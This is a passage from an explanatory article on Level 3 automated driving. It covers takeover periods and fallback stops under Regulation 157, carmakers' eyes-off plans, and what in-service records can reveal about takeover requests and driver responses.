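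The argument is strong. A car that can drive safely through a 10-second takeover period and then stop on its own already has much of what Level 4 requires. The closer a car gets to Level 4, the less its safety depends on the driver responding quickly. A driver who is watching a film is also a poor backup if the car can't drive safely for those 10 seconds.

Choosing where to stop is the hard part, because a car that halts in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle like those the two BlueCruise Fords hit. Regulation 157 therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the fallback, which lets it reach a hard shoulder where there is one. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power to its sensors, the car may not be able to reach the shoulder even though a driver might.

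Ford, General Motors and Honda still plan eyes-off cars. Ford intends to offer its system on affordable electric models from 2028. Doug Field, who leads its electric vehicle and software work, argues that the company can start saving drivers time immediately. This is a fair argument against waiting for Level 4, which could take years to cover an ordinary commute. Cost is the obvious objection, because a McKinsey survey cited by Reuters found that a motorway Level 3 system could cost up to $1.5 billion to develop, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works in cities.

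These positions are closer than they sound. A carmaker could sell a system that drives a known stretch of motorway, announces the exit several minutes ahead, and handles everything unexpected by slowing down or pulling over. The driver would still take over, but never in a hurry. The car could also display why it was ending the trip early, and the driver would have time to read it. Whether the Ford, GM and Honda systems will work like this depends on how they handle the unexpected.

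### What service records can show

Cars in service could supply evidence that simulators lack, from real failures and from drivers who have used a system for months. The records that Regulation 157 requires would show the number of takeover requests, their broad causes, and how often the car had to stop itself. They are less suited to measuring how quickly drivers respond, because the recorder needs to store times only to the whole second. A response of 2.7 seconds could be recorded as 2 or 3.

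The recorder's entries also can't show whether a takeover request was necessary, because the driver takes over or the car stops, and either response prevents the predicted failure. Engineers could replay the recorded sensor data in simulation to estimate what would have happened, but the simulated traffic would have to react as the real traffic would have. Missed requests are even harder to find. On a drive without a request, the recorder still stores when the driver switched the system on and off, and whether by button, steering or pedal, but those entries don't show whether the system should have issued a request.

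DRIVE PILOT records the times of takeover requests and changes of control, but according to the American manual, these data stay in the vehicle and are not sent to Mercedes. An owner can ask a workshop to read them out. This protects drivers' privacy, but it also means that Mercedes cannot use these data to keep a running count of how its drivers respond. Regulation 157 leaves access to such records to national law and does not require anyone to publish totals.

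According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, guidance from China's Supreme People's Court in September 2026 lets judges order manufacturers and operators to hand over complete driving records when they need them to establish the cause of a crash. This will produce more evidence about crashes, which researchers already hear about.

Neither S&P Global's nor TimesLIVE's account of the retreat gives figures for takeover requests, response times or emergency stops, although the two German systems had been on sale for years. Manufacturers could publish totals per thousand hours of use, broken down by cause and software version, without revealing much about any individual driver. Robotaxi companies could report the number of questions sent to assistants per thousand kilometres and the share answered wrongly. They could estimate that share by having a second person review a random sample.
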